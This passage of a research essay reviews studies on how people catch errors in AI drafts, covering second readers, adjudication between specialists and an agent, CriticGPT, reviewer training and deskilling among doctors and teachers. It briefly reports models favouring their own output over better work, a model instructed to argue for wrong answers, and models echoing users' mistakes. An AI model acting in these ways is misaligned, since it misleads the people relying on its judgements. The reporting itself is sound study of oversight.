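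The students' willingness to disagree with the system probably explains this. Those with AI only during diagnosis rejected its verdict on 67% of the scans it got wrong and 23% of those it got right. Their errors were therefore spread fairly evenly, covering about a third of the scans the system got wrong and a quarter of those it got right. If they had all copied the system, they would all have made its five errors, and a committee would have been no better than one student.

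These were novices using an image classifier that gave a probability and some measurements, so they still had to look at the scan. Doctors who receive a finished reply may copy more, and in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, many sent faulty drafts unchanged.

### Adjudicating between two verdicts

When two readers disagree about a draft, a clinic could always hold it back, which creates more false alarms, or always release it, which lets more errors through. It could instead adjudicate by comparing the evidence for each verdict, which can keep the second reader's correct objections and discard the mistaken ones.

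*DeepFact* is the most detailed test of adjudication between a person and a model. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory, each with at least one peer-reviewed first-author paper. Each student wrote six research questions in their own field. Three AI research systems answered the questions with long reports, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking.

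The specialists judged whether claims sampled from these reports were supported by the research literature, not just by the source a report cited. Of the 621 claims in the main test, 143 had known answers. The researchers had made 120 of those false by altering real sentences, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The other 23 were narrow claims the researchers had confirmed. The specialists knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but they judged only 60.8% of the known-answer claims correctly.

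Next, a model-based agent searched for evidence and gave its own verdict on each claim, with reasons. Where it disagreed with the specialist, the specialist compared the two sets of evidence and could keep or change the verdict. The specialists didn't know how good the agent was, and the researchers told them that both sides made mistakes. The known-answer claims fell into these groups in the first round:

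| Specialist alone | Agent | Specialist after comparing | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

The agent corrected the specialists on 22.4% of the claims and misled them on 2.8%. On another 13.3%, the specialists kept their correct answer when the agent was wrong. The specialists' accuracy rose to 80.4%, although the agent alone was right on only about 73% of the claims. The specialists and the agent disagreed on 63 claims, and the specialists settled 51 of these (81%) correctly. Always siding with the agent would have settled 63% of them correctly.

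The specialists' sensitivity (d′) in telling good corrections from bad ones was about 1.8. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people given plain advice on logic questions had a d′ of 0.3. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the specialists could look up evidence, whereas Bo's participants had only the model's argument.

The specialists' misses and the agent's were almost uncorrelated (r ≈ 0.02), so the agent was close to an ideal second reader. The method's main weakness is the 11.2% of claims that both got wrong. These claims produced no disagreement, so nobody had a reason to recheck them, and the specialists corrected none of them in that round.

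The second and third rounds used a stronger agent, DeepFact-Eval, which the researchers had built to search widely for documents and then query each one in detail.

| Round | Specialists' task | Claims needing work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Judge alone | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | Adjudicate against a general agent using GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
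| 2 | Adjudicate against DeepFact-Eval using GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | Adjudicate against DeepFact-Eval using GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

Together, the three rounds of adjudication took about half as much time as the first judgements. Per claim, the first round took a little over half as long as judging from scratch, and the later rounds took about 30% as long, perhaps because the specialists already knew the reports.

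An organisation with less time could adjudicate only some of the disagreements. Huang and colleagues calculated that if the specialists had handled a random half of the disagreements in each round, accuracy after three rounds would have been 85.3%, the same as after two full rounds. They also tried accepting a change only when a second agent agreed with the specialist. This helped slightly in the second round and hurt slightly in the third, so it blocked some good corrections as well as bad ones.

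### How much of the gain came from adjudication

Because 120 of the 143 known-answer claims were false, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, which is higher than the specialists scored in the first two stages and only slightly below their score in the third. Rejecting more claims therefore tends to raise the score, and a greater readiness to reject may explain some of the specialists' improvement. Across the whole test, only 27% of the claims the researchers had not altered were unsupported, so rejecting all of those would have been right just 27% of the time.

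Greater suspicion can't be the whole explanation, though. A score of 90.9% means 130 correct verdicts, and only 120 of the claims were false, so the specialists must have accepted at least ten of the 23 true ones. Their hit rate and false alarm rate would show how much better they became at telling true claims from false ones, but the overall score is consistent with a wide range of values for both. Their starting score, for instance, shows only that they had caught between 53% and 73% of the false claims.

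The same specialists also saw the same claims up to four times. They might have corrected some mistakes just by reconsidering a claim without help, and no comparison group did that. They corrected none of the claims that both they and the agent had got wrong, but this doesn't show that reconsidering alone has no effect, because the agent's agreement gave them no reason to reconsider. A better test would send a random sample of claims back to the specialists with a note that someone disagreed, but with no evidence.

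The agents also improved from round to round, so the rise from 80.4% to 90.9% doesn't show that repeated adjudication keeps helping. A single round with the strongest agent might have done as well. Huang and colleagues found that when one agent adjudicated between its own verdict and another's, the result was more accurate than the other agent's verdicts. It made little difference whether the stronger or the weaker agent adjudicated. They conclude that the available evidence limited accuracy more than the adjudicator's skill at weighing it did.

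This suggests that a clinic should require a second reader to give a reason that the first can check. A doctor can confirm within seconds that "the chart lists warfarin, and the reply doesn't mention it," but if the second reader says only that "something seems off about this reply," the doctor has to choose between that impression and their own.

### Models as error finders

A model can also be the second reader, and it costs far less than a colleague. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test at OpenAI of CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code and recorded what they had done. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then spent about 50 minutes reviewing each code example.

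CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, but it also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial faults more often. Contractors who started from its comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own. The people in these teams therefore mainly removed false alarms, and the teams would probably also miss a bug that CriticGPT missed.

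The team could make the critic report more or fewer problems. Longer lists included more real bugs but also more false claims, as happens when a human reviewer flags problems more readily. An organisation buying a critic should ask for both the share of bugs it catches and its rate of false claims, since a supplier can raise the first by making the list longer.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with its critique and gave it a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without critiques gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures come from different sets of answers, because the 24% covers only those CriticGPT had flagged. CriticGPT was therefore useful for choosing what to recheck, though about three quarters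 of the answers it flagged did not receive a much lower rating.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared models with several kinds of human reader in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*. They used 100 radiology reports containing 120 errors in total and 100 without errors. Radiologists at one hospital had made the errors in their ordinary work and later corrected them.

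| Reader | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 4% |
| Junior radiologists | 80% | 1% |
| Senior radiologists | 78% | 0% |
| Non-radiologists | 66% | 13% |
| Non-physicians | 38% | 17% |

The two models, both now well out of date, were about as good as the radiologists. But the study left out revised misdiagnoses, disputed cases, and reports whose errors could be confirmed only by looking at the images again. The remaining errors, such as "left" written for "right", were ones a reader could find in the text. DeepSeek-R1 had also helped to compile the list of errors, although a senior radiologist made the final decisions. The list omits any error that both the model and the radiologists missed, which probably raises DeepSeek-R1's measured hit rate.

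The readers had different strengths. DeepSeek-R1 caught 93% of errors of meaning, compared with 74% for the senior radiologists. Junior radiologists caught 84% of wrongly added content, while DeepSeek-R1 caught 53%, or ten of 19. Such differences are useful to a clinic choosing a pair of readers. If DeepSeek-R1 misses 17% of errors and a junior radiologist misses 20%, both miss about 3% when their misses are independent and about 11% when the correlation is 0.5. The clinic would have to compare their misses error by error to find out which estimate is closer.

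### What happens to the drafts the critic passes

A critic's flags, like a doctor's, are less reliable when errors are rare. Suppose a critic with DeepSeek-R1's detection and false-alarm rates screens 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong. It flags about 42 wrong drafts and 29 sound ones, so most of its flags are right. If only ten of the drafts are wrong, it flags about eight of them and 30 sound ones, so only about one flag in five is right. A doctor who has dismissed several false alarms may start to dismiss real ones too.

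A critic can still save time by changing the order in which people read. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that helps security analysts sort emails reported as possible attacks. Analysts who had the agent gave verdicts that were 77% more accurate than those of analysts without it, and they found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute. Both the agent's ordering of the queue and its explanations made analysts more efficient. The experiment was randomised, but Bono works for Microsoft, so an outside trial would be welcome.

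Sorting the drafts also concentrates errors in the flagged pile. In the example with 50 wrong drafts, about 59% of the flagged drafts contain an error, which should help keep the doctor alert. The other 930 or so contain eight or nine errors, fewer than one in 100. People miss the largest share of errors when errors are this rare, and the critic has also passed these drafts as sound. The clinic won't know what the critic misses unless it samples the unflagged drafts and checks them thoroughly.

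### Models judging their own work

A model that checks its own draft may repeat the mistakes it made while writing. Planted errors, like those in the traffic-light trial, can hide this weakness. In *DeepFact*, researchers supplied the false claims, so the study doesn't show how well an agent finds its own errors. McAleese and colleagues likewise warn that their planted bugs differed from the errors models naturally make.

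Models also tend to favour their own work. In Epoch AI's November tests, Hong found that models preferred it to better human work. A company that asks a model to choose between the model's own draft and an employee's could therefore discard the better one.

A model that prefers its own answer isn't always biased, since a strong model's answer may be the best. To separate bias from quality, researchers can compare how often a model prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers an equally wrong answer from another model. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which models still favoured their own judgements, and those of models from the same family, after researchers had accounted for quality.

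Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own output and could make it worse. If so, upgrading a clinic's model may not make it a fairer judge of its own drafts.

A critic model from another company should help with self-preference, but models from different companies may still have learned the same mistakes from similar text. People can also overestimate how much a second opinion adds, as the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did with AI predictions. A doctor might likewise be too reassured when two models approve a draft.

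The clinic has more control over what the critic sees. Even the model that wrote the ibuprofen reply might notice that the reply doesn't mention warfarin if the clinic gave it the medication list and, before showing it the draft, asked what a safe answer would have to mention.

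## Training reviewers

A clinic can train its doctors to notice when a drafted reply about painkillers leaves out a patient's warfarin. It could teach them how models fail, for example that drafts often overlook a patient's other medicines. It could build a habit of opening the medication list before approving any reply about painkillers. It could also develop their skill at finding errors, so that they think of blood thinners when they read "ibuprofen". Doctors can learn one of these without the others. A doctor might know that drafts omit medicines but never open the list, or open it every time without seeing why warfarin matters.

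### Courses in AI literacy

AI literacy courses mostly teach facts about how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them sensibly. The doctors in Qazi's trial had taken a 20-hour course, but it didn't make them immune to planted errors, even though the trial's registration, which Veeva reproduces, required hands-on practice in writing prompts and evaluating content. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

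Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, included an untrained group. They randomly gave 36 Estonian students in their final year of school either a written lesson or a control text. Both introduced ChatGPT and its strengths, but the lesson also explained that ChatGPT works by predicting text, showed examples of its hallucinations and gave advice on using it. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the lesson and 0.9 minutes on the control text. They then attempted eight maths puzzles, each with a recommended answer from ChatGPT, which was wrong for four of them. Students could accept the answer or choose another. The d′ values here are calculated from the average rates.

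| | Lesson (19 students) | Control text (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected right answers | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The small drop in over-reliance could be due to chance, but the rise in under-reliance was statistically significant. The lesson seems to have made students more willing to reject answers without helping them tell which ones were wrong. Across both groups, students rejected a wrong answer 69 times but then found the right one only 22 times, about as often as if they had guessed.

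With so few students, the lesson's true effect on over-reliance could be anything from a 27-point reduction to a 13-point increase. Puppart and Aru cite two experiments with other AI systems in which a short text did reduce over-reliance. In one, Chiang and Yin warned people that the system was less accurate on unfamiliar data, which gave them a way to recognise the risky cases.

Many specialists have not had even a short lesson. In May 2026, Marchi and Corbetta surveyed 118 doctors in ten countries who examine and treat lungs with instruments such as bronchoscopes (*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, 2026). Only 38% said they already knew the term "automation bias", but 81% considered it clinically relevant once the questionnaire had defined it. Marchi and Corbetta conclude that these doctors are motivated but lack the vocabulary. That may be true,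 but people readily agree that a risk matters when someone has just described it to them. Teaching doctors the term also might not help them catch more errors.

### Teaching where a particular model fails

A more specific lesson tells reviewers which outputs to distrust. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding whether a pattern of failure is worth teaching:

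Coverage = wrong outputs that fit the pattern ÷ all wrong outputs

Error ratio = wrong outputs that fit the pattern ÷ right outputs that fit it

Suppose 50 of a clinic's 1,000 drafts are wrong, including 12 of the 60 about painkillers. The painkiller pattern has a coverage of 24% (12 of the 50 errors) and an error ratio of 0.25 (12 wrong drafts to 48 correct ones). Teaching doctors this pattern would direct them to the 6% of drafts that contain almost a quarter of the errors.

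Stringham and colleagues tested such lessons by asking 20 people whether they would use an AI system for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. The researchers then taught the participants the strengths and weaknesses of GPT-3.5, an old model, and had them make the same 20 decisions again. Eighteen of the 20 people became better at predicting where the model would fail. Some of that gain may have come from seeing the questions twice, since the study had no comparison group that repeated them without the lesson.

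The lesson also misled people on some subjects. Their predictions for questions about global facts rose from 13% correct to 87%, but for moral scenarios they fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied the patterns where they didn't fit. In an earlier experiment with the same questions and patterns, Mozannar and colleagues found that teaching didn't make people's final answers more accurate. Someone who knows that the model is unreliable may still be unable to answer the question, though a doctor who can check the medication list is better able to do so.

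As models improve, there may be fewer error patterns to teach reviewers. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 was wrong at least a third of the time on five types of problem, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one such type, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors.

### The habit of checking

Some evidence suggests that a short workshop can change what people do. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) compared 76 French pupils who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. The workshop covered how language models fail, and pupils practised judging whether an answer met their goal and asking again if it didn't. Two days later, everyone solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out important information.

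When pupils used one of the incomplete questions, those who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for those who had not. They were not significantly better at telling complete questions from incomplete ones, so the workshop seems to have changed their habits more than their skill. Their final answers scored 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for the other pupils.

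School timetables determined which pupils attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in ability. The workshop also didn't teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, which is the habit clinic staff most need. It is unknown whether any of these habits would last through a month of mostly sound answers.

Training can also change how people ask for advice, which matters because models tend to repeat a user's mistakes. In Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, lessons in prompting and AI literacy made the model less likely to copy people's incorrect rankings. However, people's mistakes still affected its advice and made their final work worse.

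### Planted errors in live work

Many airports use threat image projection because screeners almost never see a real bomb. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener presses the alarm button, the software immediately reveals whether it planted the item. If it did, the screener inspects the image again with the planted item removed, in case the bag also holds a real threat. If the screener doesn't respond in time, a message reports the miss, as Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. European Union rules require more training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a set level.

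Planting targets makes them more common, which should make screeners more willing to report one. The formula for setting a threshold gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If 1% of drafts are wrong and the clinic plants errors in another 3%, the doctor in the earlier example would catch about 23% of the errors instead of 2%, and the false alarm rate would rise from about 0.1% to 3%. Real reviewers adjust their thresholds less than the formula prescribes, so they would probably miss fewer errors without planting and gain less from it.

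In laboratory experiments on luggage screening, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped searchers keep a sensible threshold for reporting targets afterwards, when targets were rare and feedback had stopped. This kind of practice addresses reluctance to flag errors, but it wouldn't teach the knowledge needed to recognize them, such as which medicines interact.

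Evidence from airports is mostly about measuring screeners' skill. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years at one airport. Screeners who caught more of them were also more likely to catch real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through, which is good evidence that the scores reflect detection skill. But every screener saw planted images, so the data can't show whether seeing them improved anyone's detection.

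A fair score also takes many planted errors. Reliability runs from 0, when scores are pure chance, to 1, when they reflect only real differences between people. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. A standard formula predicts the reliability of a test k times as long:

New reliability = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here r is the reliability of the original test. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person tested. Reaching that would take about 170 planted images. If a clinic planted errors in 2.9% of its drafts, as this airport did with bags, each doctor would have to review about 5,900 drafts. The clinic could assess its doctors as a group much sooner.

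Reviewers may also learn to recognize planted errors by signs that real errors lack. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and 34% of the images showed visible flaws or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. A sentence that a manager inserts into a model's draft could stand out in the same way. The clinic could avoid this by reusing errors the model has made, with the patients' details changed. It would also need software that stops a planted draft from reaching a patient if the doctor approves it.

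### Practising confidence

In a calibration exercise, reviewers judge drafts whose faults the trainer already knows and state their confidence in each verdict. The trainer then reveals the answers and shows reviewers how often they were right at each confidence level. A doctor who is right on only 75% of the verdicts given with 95% confidence learns to recheck drafts that seem that safe. Trainers can use the Brier score to track progress between sets.

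People can quickly learn to match their confidence to their accuracy, but the skill doesn't always carry over to other tasks. In *Training for Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 judgements with detailed feedback. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to two others, so a clinic should train reviewers on the kind of drafts they will check.

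The benefit of training can last if people keep practising. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues gave some participants in forecasting tournaments less than an hour of training in reasoning about probability. Over four years of tournaments, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were consistently 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters. However, the participants were predicting world events rather than reviewing text.

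The closest experiment with a language model tested feedback without formal lessons. In Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 123 students discussed five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5 and learned the right answer after each conversation. For some students, the researchers had instructed the model to argue for the wrong answer on the first four questions. When the model's answer differed from theirs, these students changed their minds 56% of the time on the first question and 35% on the fourth.

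On the fifth question, which the researchers chose because the student was unsure of it, the model still persuaded 61% of these students, even though they rated it as often wrong. They had learned some general distrust from the feedback, but the students as a group were no better at telling good arguments from bad. On that question, the group accepted 82% of the false answers the model argued for and 76% of the true ones, a difference that could be chance. In the experiments without feedback, participants didn't learn to distrust the assistant. They followed a consistently wrong assistant 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38% of the time.

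A doctor reviewing drafts that are 95% right doesn't need more general distrust. The doctor needs feedback on why particular drafts were wrong.

### Error-finding drills

Drills offer that kind of feedback. The learner marks errors in practice material, then sees which of the known errors they missed. At two airports, screeners practised for about 20 minutes a week with software that adapted to their ability. At first they were much worse at finding bombs than guns, but within several months they found both about equally well. They also improved on items they hadn't practised with. The practice was ongoing, so the results don't show how long the skill would last without it.

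The proportion of faulty cases in a practice set affects how reviewers judge later cases. Pusic and colleagues (2012), in *Prevalence of Abnormal Cases in an Image Bank Affects the Learning of Radiograph Interpretation*, had trainee doctors practise on ankle X-rays. Trainees whose practice sets contained more fractures later caught more fractures but also raised more false alarms. Similarly, doctors who practise on drafts of which half are wrong will probably become more suspicious of the drafts they review afterwards.

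In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (1995), Porter, Votta and Basili had 48 graduate students look for faults in written descriptions of what a program should do. Students who followed a procedure for finding one class of fault, with specific questions to answer, found roughly 35% more faults than those who used a general checklist or their own methods. The general checklist was no better than having none. A drill for doctors could similarly teach them to list every medicine that would make a model's advice dangerous and then look for each in the chart.

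Proofreaders practise by marking up a text and comparing their corrections with an answer key. This is mainly practice in spotting errors of spelling, punctuation and consistency, which language models seldom make, and few controlled studies have measured how much it helps.

People may learn to handle only the failures they meet in training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with an automatic alarm and fault diagnosis. The alarm missed faults during training for some of them, while the others were only told that failures might happen. Those who had experienced the misses were better at noticing them later, but no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Practice with invented kidney tests may therefore do little to help a doctor notice that warfarin has been left out.

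*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the older research, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is a fair warning not to expect training to make reviewers immune, but it is too strong if it means that training can't reduce the bias at all, since practice cut one kind of error in the simulated plant.

### How little has been tried with language models

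Few trials from 2025 or 2026 apply any of these methods to text from language models, and most of their participants were school pupils or undergraduates. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* included 21 sources, only five of which were empirical studies or model evaluations. In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) suggest giving medical students AI-written lists of diagnoses that contain plausible but physiologically inconsistent options. This is a sensible drill, but they present it as a proposal, not a tested method.

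There appears to be no published trial in which professionals practised on planted errors in machine-written drafts and then reviewed new drafts weeks later. Such a trial needn't be enormous. To detect an increase from 30% to 45% in the share of errors caught, researchers would need about 160 errors per group, or eight for each of 20 doctors. They would need somewhat more than 20 doctors per group, because one doctor's verdicts tend to resemble each other, and they would also have to count false alarms.

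### Losing the underlying skill

Training may also have to make up for skill that reviewers lose on the job. Doctors who only approve drafted replies get less practice at asking what else each patient takes than doctors who regularly write their own, and they may become worse at noticing when a draft leaves that question out.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared 1,443 examinations that experienced doctors in Poland did without AI, some before and some after their centres introduced an AI system. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Given the number of examinations, the true fall could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points.

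Marchi and Corbetta treat this as proof that using AI can erode a skill. Sánchez more cautiously calls it a signal, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes. One reason for caution is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the original 28.4%, although randomised trials have found that AI raises detection. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, detection rose from 40.4% to 54.8%. The Polish doctors may have lost skill that the AI only partly replaced, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% could also be due to chance.

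*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports a similar result for people judging text. Over four weeks, participants judged whether items were misinformation, with and without a chatbot's help. They did much better with it, but their accuracy on the items they judged alone afterwards declined. The decline was steeper within a session than between sessions, so some of it may have been tiredness or a brief dependence on the chatbot rather than a lasting loss of skill.

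People can also learn from working with AI. In the study by He and colleagues, medical students who saw an image classifier's output only during training later did slightly better on their own than those who never saw it. Liu, Han and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which medical students with an AI-driven learning platform scored 84.5 and other students scored 81.7. But the students with the platform also increased their daily study time by 41.5%, which could explain the difference.

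People can complete a task with AI without learning how to do it themselves. In *The effectiveness of large language models in medical AI research for physicians* (2025), 64 junior eye doctors had two weeks to build a system for identifying cataracts. Of those with ChatGPT, 87.5% finished, compared with 25% of those without. ChatGPT greatly increased how many finished, but measuring what they learned would require testing them without it.

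Whether AI use builds or erodes skill probably depends on whether people still attempt the work themselves. In Marchi and Corbetta's survey, 84% of the specialists wanted training sessions without AI, and 70% supported a minimum number of procedures without it. American aviation rules similarly require pilots to keep flying by hand. The survey measured opinions, though, and nobody has established how much unaided work is enough. A clinic could start by having doctors write one reply in ten before seeing the AI's draft, then compare the two. Doctors would immediately see if the draft left out a question they had asked, such as one about blood thinners, and they might learn from questions in the draft that they had forgotten to ask.

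## Teachers checking grades, feedback and lesson plans

A teacher who uses a language model for marking has to review far more judgements than a doctor clearing an inbox, and each one matters less. Suppose a science teacher gives 120 pupils a weekly test with ten short answers, and a model marks it. Checking each of the 1,200 answers for ten seconds would take three hours and twenty minutes. If the model marks 3% of them wrongly, the teacher has 36 errors to find, and in most cases one pupil loses a mark or two.

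Marks also follow a pupil, because schools use them to decide who moves up a set or takes a harder course. Random errors largely cancel out over a year, but a consistent error doesn't:

Typical error in a pupil's average = √(b² + s² ÷ n)

Here b is the consistent error, s is the typical size of the random errors and n is the number of grades. If the random errors are about one mark and the pupil gets 25 grades, the average is typically out by 0.2 marks. If the model also takes off half a mark each time, perhaps because it scores short answers too low, the average is typically out by 0.54 marks, and adding more grades barely reduces the error.

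Wrong feedback can do more damage than a wrong mark, because pupils may learn the error. A pupil who reads in feedback that heavy objects always fall faster may repeat that in the next test. If the same error is in the lesson plan, all 120 pupils may repeat it.

### Wrong marks from colleagues and machines

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested whether teachers correct a wrong mark. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers an exercise in the teacher's own subject with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list stated which of the five answers were right. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, for which the fair mark was 8, and the others saw one with a single right answer, for which it was 2. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or to an AI grading system, and each teacher then gave their own mark. The main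 measure was:

Grading fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who gave the fair mark had a gap of 0.

| Suggested mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Difference after adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

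When the mark was too harsh, the AI label made the gap 22% larger, after adjusting for differences between the teachers such as age, subject and county. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%.

When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. This result alone doesn't show that the label was harmless, because the interval includes effects in either direction as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis did find that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

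Even when the mark supposedly came from a colleague, the gaps were much larger than anything the AI label added. If every teacher had kept the 5, the average gap would have been 3, so nearly half of the harsh error and about two thirds of the lenient one remained under the colleague's name. As in the trial of doctors with flawed recommendations, most of the harm may come from seeing a wrong answer, regardless of its source.

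However, no group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap the suggested 5 caused. Some teachers might give a pupil with one right answer more than 2 out of 10 anyway, for trying. The effect of the label held when the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by a point.

### Why teachers deferred, and which ones

After marking, the teachers rated the grader's ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and how well they understood the reasons for the mark. Goulas and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much, if any, of the label's effect on the teachers' marks came from changing their opinion of the grader.

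For harsh marks, the analysis attributes 73% of the label's effect to perceived ability and nearly half to perceived responsibility. These shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap, so they can't be separate causes. For lenient marks, the difference was reversed on all five ratings. Teachers rated the AI lower than a colleague and corrected its marks more strongly.

Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because they saw the AI as competent and accountable. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both scenarios. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have rated the grader to justify their decision. The researchers call the analysis suggestive. A stronger test would randomly assign teachers to be told that the grader had either a good or a bad record.

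The label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's or doctorate (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who rated their own technological skills highly (0.49). Among older teachers, science and mathematics teachers, and those with less education or less confidence in their technological skills, the effect was small and could be due to chance. But the intervals for some of these groups overlap, so a school shouldn't rely on these differences to choose who checks grades.

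The task was deliberately easy. Teachers only had to count the right answers, so those who left the mark too low probably knew how to correct it. They may have seen no reason to bother, since no real pupil would receive the mark. The typical teacher finished the survey in about seven minutes, in return for a 50-cent donation to charity.

Each teacher also judged only one exercise, and the suggested mark was always wrong, so the experiment can't measure a false alarm rate or show whether teachers could tell wrong marks from right ones. In ordinary marking, teachers aren't given a list of the right answers and may have already marked dozens of tests that evening. Those conditions could make them rely on the AI more, although knowing the pupil could help them notice a surprising mark. The safest conclusion is that teachers can accept an obviously wrong mark when they review it, and that they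 are slightly more likely to accept a harsh one if it is attributed to an AI.

### A number about authorship changes the mark

A machine's output can also affect the marks teachers give when it doesn't suggest a mark. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, asked 214 university teachers to mark the same paper on online education. Each teacher also saw a report from a fictitious program that claimed to detect AI-written text. The reports gave different percentages of AI content, and some highlighted four ordinary sentences in red.

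| Average mark out of 100 | "7% AI content" | "87% AI content" |
|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 73.3 | 60.6 |
| Four sentences in red | 71.9 | 51.6 |

A teacher who thinks a model wrote the paper has some reason to lower the mark for originality, but not the mark for logical structure, because an argument is equally sound whoever wrote it. Without highlighting, the higher percentage lowered the rating for logical structure too, from 4.5 to 3.5 out of 7.

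The drop could be smaller in practice, because the experiment used one paper and two extreme percentages, and only 7.5% of the teachers had ever used such a program. Teachers can avoid the problem by marking the paper before opening the report, though Du and colleagues didn't test that order.

### Trained tutors and lay people

Teachers should be better than other people at catching a model's errors about teaching. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay people recruited online. Everyone first had a short lesson on praising pupils well, which means naming what the pupil did and crediting effort instead of just saying "good job". They then judged whether examples of praise met that standard, in sets of 20, with and without GPT-4's verdicts. The researchers chose the examples so that GPT-4 was right on 80% of them.

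The table compares judgements made without AI and with a bare verdict. The d′ values are calculated from the two rejection rates.

| | Tutors | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with GPT-4's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Rejected wrong verdicts | 34.0% | 24.5% |
| Rejected right verdicts | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

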